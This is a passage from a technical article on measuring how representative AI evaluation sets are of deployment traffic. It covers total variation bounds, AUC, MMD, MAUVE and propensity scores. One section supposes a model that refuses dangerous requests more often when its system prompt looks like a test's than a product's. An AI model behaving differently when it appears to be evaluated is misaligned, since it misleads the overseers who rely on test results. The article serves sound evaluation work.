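Most models are far less extreme than that. If r(x) always lies between a and b, the same argument limits the gap to (b − a) × TV. The telephone company's assistant has success rates 25 points apart on tidy and hurried questions, so its gap can be at most 25 × 0.7 = 17.5 points. Its actual gap is also 17.5 points, because the gap always equals this limit when there are only two groups of inputs.

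### From accuracy to distance

TV also limits how well a classifier can do. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the limit for detectors of AI-written text, and the argument works for any two sources. If both sources are equally likely, the best guess for an input x is whichever source produces it more often. The probability that x occurs and this guess is wrong is ½ min(p(x), q(x)), which sums to ½(1 − TV) over all inputs. The best possible *balanced accuracy* is therefore (1 + TV)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on test items and its accuracy on traffic items, so it doesn't depend on how large each sample is.

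An actual classifier makes at least as many errors as the ideal one. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, turn this around to get

TV ≥ 1 − 2 × error,

which is the same as 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The estimate falls short of the true TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess error over the ideal. A measured accuracy therefore gives a minimum for TV and no maximum. This is unfortunate, because the guarantee on the transfer gap needs a maximum.

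On the two web collections that Mansour and Heckel compared, their word-based classifier reached 63% accuracy, which puts TV at 0.26 or more, while their fine-tuned language model reached 87.4%, which puts it at 0.75 or more. Someone who ran only the first classifier and took 0.26 as the distance would expect a gap of at most 26 points, but the largest possible gap is at least 75 points.

There is no general way to prove that a classifier was strong enough for a score near 50% to be reassuring. Tao and colleagues show that their estimate converges to the true total variation (TV) distance when both samples follow normal distributions and the classifier is of a suitable kind. They also show that it converges faster when the distributions are far apart. Estimation is therefore harder for an evaluator who hopes to show that a test set is close to traffic.

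A score near 100% removes the guarantee, because a TV close to 1 allows a gap of up to 100 points. The gap may still be zero, as it is for a model that does equally well on every kind of input. By the same conversion, the two public chat collections that are easiest to tell apart, at 86.8% accuracy, have a TV of at least 0.74.

Held-out accuracy is an estimate, so the lower bound on TV should be calculated from the lower end of its confidence interval. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out items, half of them from each source, the 95% lower limit on its accuracy is about 88.4%, and TV is at least 0.77 with the same confidence. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) derives bounds of this kind from a classifier's scores, where the probability that the bound exceeds the true distance is set to a chosen small value.

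The minimum TV implied by a classifier's score still holds if the classifier sees only a simplified version of each text, because, as Schnell points out, simplifying can reduce the separation between two sources but can't add to it. If a classifier that works on embeddings shows a TV of at least 0.8, the full texts are at least that far apart too. The minimum doesn't hold for single texts if the classifier judges them in bundles. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the TV between bundles of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, as long as the two sources differ at all. For example, if 45% of test questions and 55% of customers' messages contain a typing error, and nothing else differs, TV is 0.1 and the best possible accuracy on one message is 55%. Given 400 messages from the same source, a program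 that counts typing errors would identify the source correctly about 98% of the time, but the result per message would still differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two sources.

### From AUC to distance

An AUC corresponds to a range of distances. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of traffic items that a classifier correctly flags as traffic against the share of test items that it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold changes.

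At any threshold, the flagged inputs are a set of inputs, so the two shares can differ by at most TV. The curve therefore never rises more than TV above the diagonal, and it can't go above 1. Chakraborty and colleagues integrate this limit to get

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Solving for TV gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)), which holds for every classifier. At an AUC of 0.90, the lower bound is 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55.

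AUC sets a maximum on TV only if the classifier is optimal, meaning that it ranks inputs by how much more common they are in traffic than in the evaluation set. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains that ranking by this ratio makes the curve concave, so it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. At some threshold, the optimal curve is TV above the diagonal. The area under the straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve is (1 + TV)/2. The curve lies on or above those lines, so AUC ≥ (1 + TV)/2. TV is therefore at most 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.80 at an AUC of 0.90.

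| AUC | TV is at least (any classifier) | TV is at most (optimal classifier only) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Both ends of the range can occur. If 90% of test items and 10% of traffic items are in full sentences, and nothing else differs, the AUC is 0.90 and TV is 0.80. If instead 55% of test items are of a kind that never occurs in traffic, 55% of traffic items are of a kind that never occurs in the test set, and the remaining 45% are the same in both, the AUC is again 0.90 but TV is only 0.55. Reporting balanced accuracy with the AUC helps to distinguish such cases, since its best possible value is 90% in the first and about 78% in the second.

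### The proxy A-distance and the joint error

Research on *domain adaptation*, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, expresses the same classifier error on a different scale. The *proxy A-distance* is

2 × (1 − 2 × error),

where the error is the classifier's error in telling the two kinds of data apart. It is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect separation, and half of it is the minimum for TV derived above. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, compute it with a linear classifier or a small neural network, and it requires no work beyond the classifier two-sample test.

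The measure is best known for its connection to a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). The paper asks when a spam filter trained on some people's email will work on someone else's. It first proves a bound based on twice the TV, then gives two reasons to replace TV. Nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. TV is also stricter than necessary, because it considers every possible set of inputs, including sets unrelated to where a model makes mistakes.

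Their main bound uses a narrower distance. With the test set in place of the training data and traffic as the new data, it is

error in traffic ≤ error on the test set + ½ d + s + λ.

The bound holds for every model in a chosen class of binary classifiers, such as all linear classifiers. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of each sample, and the distance d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. The term s accounts for the finite number of unlabelled inputs. The last term, λ, is the *joint error*, the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single model in the class can achieve.

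The proxy A-distance differs slightly from d because it comes from a classifier trained to detect any difference between the samples, while d is based on disagreements between models. An earlier version of the theorem from 2006, which Ganin and colleagues restate, uses the distance that the proxy approximates. It includes that full distance instead of half of d, and also has a joint-error term.

The bound is too loose to produce a usable number for a language model. With m unlabelled inputs from each source, s is 4√((2D log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where 1 − δ is the confidence level and D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For linear classifiers on 384-number embeddings, D is 385. With 5,000 inputs from each source and 95% confidence, s is about 4.8, which is already above 1, the highest possible error rate. Even for these classifiers, which are far simpler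 than any chat assistant, getting s down to 0.1 would take about 22 million inputs from each source.

The joint error, λ, is another obstacle, and no amount of unlabelled data removes it. Suppose the telephone company's test asks whether customers can return a router after three weeks. The correct answer was yes when the staff wrote the test, but the company has since shortened the return period to two weeks. Customers ask the same question in the same words, and it makes up 10% of both sets. A classifier finds no difference between the sets, but any fixed answer is wrong on one of them, so λ is at least 0.10. An assistant with a perfect test result would be wrong on a tenth of its traffic. The company can discover this only by checking answers to real messages, which comparing inputs was supposed to make unnecessary.

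Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the cases they care about, such as spam detection, where people mostly agree on what counts as spam. Covariate shift is a similar assumption. If it holds, the simpler limit of TV applies to a single fixed model, with no joint-error term.

### The gap as a covariance

Under the same assumption, the gap also has an exact formula. It uses the *density ratio*, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common an input is in deployment traffic than in the test set. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use this ratio as a weight, so that an average over one sample estimates an average over the other. The average of r(x) over the test set, with each item weighted by w(x), is the result in use.

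The average of w over the test set is 1, because the shares q(x) add up to 1. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, so

covariance of w and r over the test set = result in use − test result.

The transfer gap is this covariance with its sign reversed. If the model does worse on inputs that are more common in traffic than in the test, the covariance is negative and the test result is too high.

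A covariance is also the product of a correlation and two standard deviations. If a model's r(x) has a standard deviation of 0.2 over the test set and the density ratios have a standard deviation of 2.8, the gap is about 6 points when the correlation is −0.1 and 56 points when it is −1. The classifier's score doesn't depend on r(x), so it reflects only one of these three factors, the spread of the density ratios, and can't reveal the correlation. *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve* (2020) shows that the optimal classifier's ROC curve is a redrawn Lorenz curve of the density ratios, the same kind of curve economists use to show income inequality. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.80.

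Consider a test set that is 90% exam-style and 10% conversational, and traffic that is 5% exam-style and 95% conversational. The density ratio is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056, for exam-style items and 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 for conversational ones. A classifier that labels every conversational item "traffic" is right on 95% of traffic and 90% of the test set, so its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, which is the best possible. Three models could produce these results:

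| Success on exam-style items | Success on conversational items | Test result | Result in use | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | 87% | 61.5% | 25.5 points |
| 60% | 90% | 63% | 88.5% | −25.5 points |

The balanced accuracy is 92.5% for all three, so the same score can occur whether the test's results are correct, much too favorable or much too unfavorable.

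Survey researchers have a matching identity, which Meng derived in 2018 and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates. The error of an unadjusted survey average equals the correlation between being in the sample and the answer given, multiplied by the spread of the answers and by a factor that depends on the share of the population in the sample. Even a tiny correlation can make the average from a very large sample inaccurate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) reports a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to surveys and voting for Trump in 2016, which made the average from 2.3 million respondents no more accurate than one from about 400 randomly chosen voters.

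The same reasoning applies to the model that scores 87% on the test and 61.5% in use. The test score is off by 25.5 points, which is the typical error from scoring about four random traffic messages. Adding more exam-style questions in the same proportions wouldn't reduce that error.

### What reweighted items are worth

If the evaluator knows the density ratios, weighting the test items by them corrects the bias. It also makes the estimate less precise, because a few items then carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision as the reweighted sample. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the formula as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. This is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights before scaling.

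In the two-group example, 900 of the 1,000 test items have a weight of 0.056 and the other 100 have a weight of 9.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 9,028, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/9,028, or about 111. Most of the information comes from the 100 conversational items, which carry 95% of the weight. For the model with success rates of 90% and 60%, the standard error of the reweighted result is about 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 real traffic messages.

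This loss can change a lot with little change in the classifier's score. If only 1% of the test set were conversational, the best balanced accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 97%, but 1,000 items would be worth only about 11.

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) reports a similar loss in a real experiment. Young adults in Northern Uganda who were given cash grants did 337 more hours of vocational training than a comparison group. Reweighting the 2,005 participants to resemble the rest of the region's population reduced the estimated difference to 207 hours and raised its standard error from 16 to 68 hours. An unweighted sample about one eighteenth the size would have been as precise as the reweighted one.

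Effective sample size is a rule of thumb for the precision of any particular result. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) assumes that the spread of outcomes is unrelated to the weights, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that the number can't fully describe how precise a given estimate will be. If the model succeeded on every conversational item and on 60% of exam-style ones, the heavily weighted items would all have the same outcome, and the reweighted result would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. That is lower than the 0.4 points from 1,000 real traffic messages, even though the effective sample size would still be 111.

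### Same input, different behaviour

The covariance identity requires the model's expected result on an input to be the same in the test as in traffic. If it isn't, the gap has a second part, which is the difference between the model's expected results on each input in a test and in use, averaged over traffic. The density ratios contain no information about this part.

An evaluator can create the problem by accident by removing system prompts from both samples before training the classifier, which may bring its accuracy down to 50%. The model still reads those prompts, and it may refuse 99% of dangerous requests when the system prompt looks like a test's and 90% when it looks like a product's. The covariance is then zero, but the gap in refusal rates is 9 points.

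Recording more of the input makes it more plausible that r(x) is the same in both places, but it also makes the two samples easier to tell apart. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off for studies that compare treated and untreated people. Recording more facts about each person makes it more believable that people with the same facts are comparable, but it also makes it easier to predict from those facts who was treated.

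They also prove that if every input has a probability of at least η of coming from each of the two samples, no classifier can be more than 1 − η accurate. For samples of equal size, 97% accuracy therefore shows that some inputs have a density ratio of at least 32, meaning they are at least 32 times as common in one sample as in the other. At 100% accuracy, the samples share no inputs to reweight.

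If the result depends on only a few features of the input, the limit on the gap can be calculated from those features alone. For example, if the telephone assistant's success depends only on whether a message is hurried, the limit can use the TV of that feature, 0.7, even if time stamps let a classifier separate the full records perfectly. The evaluator has to argue that the chosen features are sufficient, because a classifier trained only on inputs can't confirm that they are.

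### The missing 3%

The identity also fails when some traffic has no counterpart in the test set, since w(x) would then require dividing by zero. Huang calls this an overlap violation and shows that the resulting bias depends on how much of the population is missing and how different that part is. Neither collecting more facts about the participants nor reweighting them helps. In the Ugandan experiment, everyone had filled out a grant application, so no weighting could show what the money would do for people who would never have applied.

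After perfect reweighting, a test set's remaining bias equals the missing share of traffic multiplied by the difference between the model's results on covered and missing traffic. Suppose the telephone company's questions match 97% of its traffic exactly, and the other 3% is messages about overheating routers, a subject the staff never thought of. TV is then 0.03, and even an ideal classifier would have a balanced accuracy of 51.5% and an AUC of 0.515. With 500 held-out items from each sample, that AUC is well within the range of chance. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 6,900 held-out items and a classifier that had already learned to recognise messages about overheating.

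If the assistant gives dangerous advice in a tenth of those conversations, the harm occurs in 0.3% of all traffic and never in the test. The transfer gap is 0.3 points, well within the 3 points that TV allows. But the test would show a harm rate of zero for something that happens 300 times in every 100,000 conversations, and so would a test set ten times as large written by the same staff.

For rare harms, even a very small TV gives a useless guarantee. A company that wanted to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 from a clean test would need a TV below 0.0001, which corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of 50.005%. Telling that apart from 50% would take more than 600 million held-out items. Finding the missing subject can be much easier than measuring the TV. Someone who read 200 randomly chosen customer messages would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one about an overheating router.

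## Other measures of representativeness

*Representativeness* is how closely the make-up of a test set matches that of deployment traffic. A classifier's AUC measures it only roughly. The AUC can be high because of stray formatting, or close to 0.5 even though the test set leaves out a subject that 3% of customers ask about. Other measures compare the two samples without training a classifier, and a few also show what the test set is missing.

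### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compares average similarities. It needs a *kernel*, a function k that gives any two items a similarity score. For embeddings the usual kernel is Gaussian, which gives identical items a score of 1 and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

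where x and x′ are two test items, y and y′ are two traffic items, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both samples come from the same source, items are as similar across the samples as within them, and MMD is 0 apart from sampling error. A permutation test gives the p-value.

The evaluator has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) recommends the common rule of basing this on the median distance between all pairs of items. With a Gaussian kernel and enough data, MMD detects any difference between two distributions of embeddings, but simpler kernels miss some. Gretton and colleagues note that a degree-two polynomial kernel misses any difference that leaves the mean and variance unchanged.

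The name MMD includes "maximum" because MMD can also be defined as the largest difference between the two samples' averages of any function in a certain family of smooth functions. If the model's expected result r(x) is C times a function in that family, the transfer gap is at most C × MMD. C depends on the model's results, so comparing inputs can't reveal it. Total variation distance gives a similar limit on the gap, but it also allows for models whose results jump between nearly identical inputs.

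The support assistant example shows how much MMD depends on the embedding. Suppose two messages of the same kind have similarity 1, and a tidy and a hurried message have similarity s. Tidy messages make up 90% of the test and 20% of traffic, so MMD² is 0.98 × (1 − s). An embedding that reflects tone might give s = 0.5 and an MMD of 0.70. One that mostly reflects subject matter might give s = 0.9 and an MMD of 0.31, although the transfer gap is 17.5 points in both cases.

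MMD also helps locate the difference. For any message, the evaluator can compute its average similarity to traffic minus its average similarity to the test set, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. The messages with the highest values are worth reading first because they are typical of traffic and unlike the test set.

### Fréchet and Wasserstein distances

Researchers who build image generators mostly use the *Fréchet distance*. They fit a normal distribution to each set of embeddings and compute, in the form that *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives,

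‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

μ is the mean of a set of embeddings, Σ is its covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the centres of the two sets and the second compares their spreads.

The Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their embeddings matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their Fréchet distance from the real photographs was 24.7, nominally better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs.

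Real photographs scored as high as 58.6 against other real photographs because the estimate is too high in small samples. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared two parts of one photograph collection and still got a distance of about 8.1 with 10,000 images. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), the bias is worst for embeddings with many dimensions. The covariance matrix of a 384-number embedding has 73,920 distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from 500 test questions.

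The standard estimate of MMD² has no such bias, though it is noisier in small samples. In tests on radiology images, *M3-Score* (2026) found that with 100 images, the Fréchet distance varied by 3.6% between repeated draws and an MMD-based score varied by 6.7%. But the MMD-based score's average changed by only about 5% over a twentyfold range of sample sizes. Fréchet distances can therefore be compared only between samples of the same size, which rules out comparisons across most published work.

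The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance between paired items from two samples, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible. The sliced version avoids searching for that pairing in hundreds of dimensions. It projects all the embeddings onto a random line, sorts each sample along the line, pairs the items in order and averages the distances, then repeats this for many lines. Chen says the sliced version needs fewer samples than the Fréchet distance and is better at detecting differences between samples whose means and covariances match. It is less sensitive to a difference confined to one direction, because most random lines are nearly perpendicular to that direction. In 384 dimensions, projection shrinks such a shift by a factor of about 20.

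These distances can also fail on text. Text from older language models got worse as it got longer, so a good measure should place longer text further from human writing. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that the Fréchet distance and the plain Wasserstein distance both placed it closer. Clustering the embeddings before computing the Wasserstein distance fixed the problem.

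### MAUVE

MAUVE begins with clusters. Its designers built it to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two collections of text.

1. Embed every item in both samples.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into k clusters, 500 by default.
3. Compute the share of each sample that falls in each cluster, after adding half an item to every count so that no share is zero. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
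4. For many values of λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and compute KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R), where KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) ln(P(j)/R(j)) over all clusters j.
5. Plot exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), where c is a constant, and take the area under the curve.

The KL divergence in step 4 is 0 when two lists of shares are identical and grows the more they differ. MAUVE is therefore 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for samples with almost nothing in common.

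The constant c strongly affects the MAUVE score. With one cluster of tidy messages and one of hurried messages, the support company's curve passes through (0.23, 0.28) at the default c = 5 and through (0.75, 0.77) at c = 1. *MAUVE* (2021) explains that changing c does not change the ranking of several collections, so MAUVE can show which of two test sets is closer to traffic. A single score means little without its settings and a reference score from two samples of real traffic. Seegmiller and Preum got an average of 0.96 when they compared random samples of the same traffic, with 1,000 prompts in each sample. A company with 500 questions and 500 clusters has about one question per cluster, so chance will lower its score, and it should use fewer clusters.

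Pillutla and colleagues also replaced MAUVE with the total variation distance between the two lists of cluster shares, and the ranking of their text generators stayed the same. The total variation distance is more useful to an evaluator because it puts an upper bound on the part of the transfer gap that comes from the mix of clusters. Neither measure reflects differences within a cluster.

### How the embedding changes the answer

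In Pillutla and colleagues' tests of MAUVE, the choice of embedding affected the results much more than the choice of formula. They compared MAUVE scores with people's judgments of how human-like each generator's text was. The rank correlation was 0.86 with embeddings from the language model GPT-2, 0.50 when similarity was measured by shared word sequences, and 0.29 when it was measured by shared sequences with gaps. Averages of word vectors gave the highest correlation, 0.93, although they can't distinguish a text from the same words in random order.

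The choice of text to embed can affect MAUVE more than the choice of embedding model. Mehri and colleagues compared coding conversations with real users to ones in which GPT-5.4 played the user. MAUVE was 0.86 for the raw text, 0.80 for the user's messages alone, and 0.22 for descriptions of the user's behavior. Switching between three embedding models mostly preserved the ranking of their 24 simulators, with rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.97.

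Some representations give low scores to everything, even real users. Mehri and colleagues represented each coding conversation only by what its messages did, such as inform, request or affirm. With this representation, two matched samples of real users had a MAUVE of 0.12, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.008. Without the comparison between real users, a reader could mistake a score of 0.12 for evidence that the users were unrealistic.

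### The depth-based Δ-score

*Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2023) measures how central each text is to a reference sample. The *depth* of a text is 2 minus its average cosine distance (based on the angle between embeddings) from the reference texts. The Δ-score, originally called Q, is the probability that a random text from the other sample is at least as deep as a random reference text. It is 0.5 if the two samples are equally central, and lower if the other sample's texts tend to be outliers.

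Apart from ties, subtracting the Δ-score from 1 gives the AUC of an untrained classifier whose only feature is a text's distance from the centre of the reference sample. Comparing machine-generated sentence pairs with a mostly human-written collection gave a Δ-score of about 0.41, and the average varied only from 0.39 to 0.43 across embedding models. Seegmiller and Preum recommend using samples of 500 texts and combining the score with other measures, because it reduces each text to one number.

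That reduction can hide a large gap. Suppose half of the telephone company's traffic is about faults and half about bills, the two halves are equally spread out, and the test contains only fault questions. The Δ-score is 0.5 when traffic is the reference sample, because fault and billing messages are equally deep. It falls to 0.25 when the test set is the reference, because every billing message is then an outlier. Computing the score in both directions can therefore reveal a gap that one direction would hide.

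### Missing traffic and unrealistic questions

Suppose a second company gets only fault messages, but half of its test questions are about a modem that nobody owns any more. For both companies, the best possible AUC is 0.75 and the total variation distance is 0.5. The first company has to write billing questions, while the second only has to delete the modem questions.

AUC is the same for both companies because the second case is the first with the samples swapped. Chen points out that the Fréchet distance and MMD don't change when the samples are swapped, and neither do the Wasserstein distance and MAUVE. Chen proposes adding a signed measure of whether one sample is more or less spread out than the other.

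Precision and recall measure the two failures separately. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues proposed a version for images in 2019, in which precision is the share of generated items that lie close to some real item, and recall is the share of real items that lie close to some generated one. For a test set, precision measures *realism* and recall measures *coverage*. The first company has 100% realism and 50% coverage, and the second has 50% realism and 100% coverage. An item is "close" to another if it is no farther away than that other item's k-th nearest neighbour in its own sample. An isolated traffic message is far from its k-th nearest neighbour, so even strange test questions can count as close to it and therefore as realistic.

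Mehri and colleagues use KL(real‖simulated) to measure behaviour that simulators leave out and KL(simulated‖real) to measure behaviour that they add. On one of their representations of coding conversations, the first tended to be larger (0.95 against 0.62 for GPT-5.4), which they took to suggest that simulators miss some of real users' variety. But when they compared real users with other real users, the values were 0.63 and 0.41, nearly the same ratio, so the imbalance is weak evidence that simulators miss variety.

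Looking inside the clusters was more informative, because someone can act on what they contain without knowing what a divergence of 0.95 means. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the mostly real clusters contained terse, businesslike messages, while the mostly simulated ones contained enthusiasm, greetings and thanks.

The simplest way to find both failures is a table of shares. The telephone company could sort both samples by subject:

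| Subject | Share of test set | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Connection faults | 70% | 40% |
| Billing | 5% | 30% |
| Returns | 15% | 12% |
| Discontinued modem | 10% | 0% |
| Overheating routers | 0% | 3% |
| Everything else | 0% | 15% |

In the test set, 10% of questions are on subjects that don't appear in traffic, while 18% of traffic is on subjects missing from the test set. Billing is underrepresented in the test set, but reweighting could correct this by counting each billing question six times. The total variation distance between the two mixes of subjects, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each subject's share, is 0.43.

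The company should make the same table for language, message length and number of turns. Separate tables can still miss differences in how these features combine. A test set could have the right share of French messages and the right share of billing questions even if every French test message is about faults and most French customers ask about bills. The tables also cover only the categories someone thought of, so the company should read the messages under "everything else" carefully.

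### Propensity scores in trials and surveys

Researchers who run trials and surveys already use classifiers to judge representativeness. People who join a trial differ from those who might later receive the treatment, and people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. To measure the difference, researchers model each person's *propensity score*, the probability of being in the sample given characteristics such as age and income. A classifier that separates test items from traffic estimates the same kind of probability.

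Stuart, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *The use of propensity scores to assess the generalizability of results from randomized trials*, compare the average propensity score p̂ inside and outside the trial:

Δₚ = mean p̂ in the trial − mean p̂ outside it.

As a rough guide, a difference of more than 0.25 standard deviations between the trial and the population means that applying the trial's results to the population relies heavily on extrapolation. Another proposed check is to reweight the trial's untreated group to resemble the population, then compare its outcomes with the population's actual outcomes. An evaluator could do something similar with an assistant already in service by comparing its reweighted test result with its known result in use.

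Tipton's *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?* (2014) measures the overlap between the two distributions of propensity scores. If the scores fall into bins, and bin j contains a share sⱼ of the sample and πⱼ of the population, the generalizability index is

B = Σ √(sⱼπⱼ).

Tipton's generalizability index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. As a rule of thumb, Tipton classes values of 0.90 or more as very high generalizability, 0.80 to 0.90 as high, 0.50 to 0.80 as medium, and anything lower as low.

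For the support assistant, with message style as the only characteristic and equal sample sizes, the average scores differ by about 1.4 standard deviations, far above the guideline of 0.25. Tipton's index is √(0.9 × 0.2) + √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.71, which counts as medium. If the index is B, the total variation distance can be as large as √(1 − B²), so the transfer gap can be as large as 44 points even when the index is 0.90.

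Such cut-offs are less lenient for trials than they look, because a trial estimates the difference between a treated and an untreated group, so anything that raises or lowers both groups' outcomes equally cancels out. Comparing two assistants on the same questions also cancels some of these effects, but they all remain in the success rate of a single assistant.

Survey researchers have an index with a direct link to bias. In *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (2009), Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem define the R-indicator as

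R = 1 − 2S(ρ),

where S(ρ) is the standard deviation of people's response probabilities. It is 1 if everyone is equally likely to respond. With an average response probability of ρ̄ and a standard deviation of S(y) in the answers, the bias of the survey's average is at most about

(1 − R) × S(y) / (2ρ̄).

This is the covariance argument again, with the correlation at its worst possible value. Suppose half the population responds with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Then R is 0.6, and the result of an evenly split yes-or-no question could be off by up to 20 points. Keeping that error within 5 points at the same response rate requires an R of at least 0.90. The acceptable R depends on the response rate and the tolerable bias, so no single cut-off suits every survey.

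The R-indicator is poorly suited to test sets because a test set has no response rate. The classifier's probabilities, and therefore R, depend on how many items of each kind the evaluator pooled. With equal numbers of test questions and customer messages, R for the support company is 0.30. If test questions make up only 5% of the pool, R rises to 0.84, although neither source has changed. Tipton's index doesn't depend on the proportions in the pool.

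A larger obstacle is the choice of variables. Trial researchers pick a modest number of characteristics that they expect to affect both who takes part and how well the treatment works, whereas a text classifier may use any feature of the text, including punctuation. An accuracy above about 72% rules out Tipton's top category. The two public chat collections that are easiest to tell apart, at 86.8% accuracy, could score at most 0.68 on Tipton's index, which is medium generalizability, even though both record real use.

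The practice of choosing variables carries over better than the cut-offs do. An evaluator can list the features likely to affect the model's results, such as task, language, length and how much the user leaves unsaid, and train a second classifier on those alone. If the second classifier scores low while the unrestricted one scores high, most of the separation comes from features the evaluator didn't expect to affect the results, though the evaluator may have left out a feature that does.

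In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) apply this approach to predictive models in medicine. They model the probability g(x) that a patient with characteristics x belongs to the population where a hospital will use the model. The odds g(x)/(1 − g(x)), rescaled for the sizes of the two samples, are the density ratio needed for reweighting. Their method also corrects for outcomes that are known only for some patients, such as those whose doctors ordered a test. A support company has the same problem if it learns whether a fault was fixed only from customers who fill in a survey. On intensive-care records, the method tracked the true error in the new population better than methods that corrected for only the change in population or only the missing outcomes. The method still assumes covariate shift, which nobody can verify without outcomes from the new population.

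| Measure | Range | What it detects | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier AUC | 0.5 (chance) to 1 | Any difference the classifier can learn | Whether the difference matters |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0 (same) to √2 | Any difference in embeddings, given enough data | Differences the embedding plays down |
| Fréchet distance | 0 (same) upwards | Differences in mean and covariance | Everything else, and biased in small samples |
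| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0 (same) upwards | How far embeddings would have to move | Differences confined to a few directions |
| MAUVE | 0 to 1 (same) | Different shares of clusters | Differences inside a cluster |
| Δ-score | 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no shift | Texts far from the reference sample's centre | Missing groups at the same depth |
| Precision and recall | 0 to 1 each | Unrealistic items and missing traffic, separately | How common each kind of item is |
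| Tables of shares | 0% to 100% per row | Missing, rare and invented categories | Combinations, and categories nobody listed |
| Difference in propensity scores | 0 (same) upwards, in standard deviations | Average difference on chosen variables | Variables left out |
| Generalizability index | 0 to 1 (same) | Overlap on chosen variables | Variables left out |
| R-indicator | 0 to 1 (equal response) | Uneven chances of being in the sample | Depends on the mix of the pool when used on test sets |

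## How far current test sets are from real use

Published comparisons of test sets with real use give evaluators a reference point for a new score. Few report a classifier's accuracy, and most give topic shares or average similarities. Topic shares are easy to convert into a lower bound on the best possible balanced accuracy. If 70% of test items and 30% of traffic items are about a given subject, the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.4, so the best possible balanced accuracy is at least 70%. It may be much higher, because a classifier can use features other than subject.

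### Harmful requests and ordinary chat

Kaur compared ordinary chat, a sample of 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited safety benchmarks of 520 and 400 prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model. Kaur turned every prompt into numbers with TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that few texts contain, and separately with a small embedding model.

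Word counts and embeddings gave nearly the same result. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by embeddings, but their similarity to the real chat queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, making them 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Both representations depend heavily on subject matter and vocabulary, so the difference probably comes mostly from topic, though the comparison doesn't separate topic from wording.

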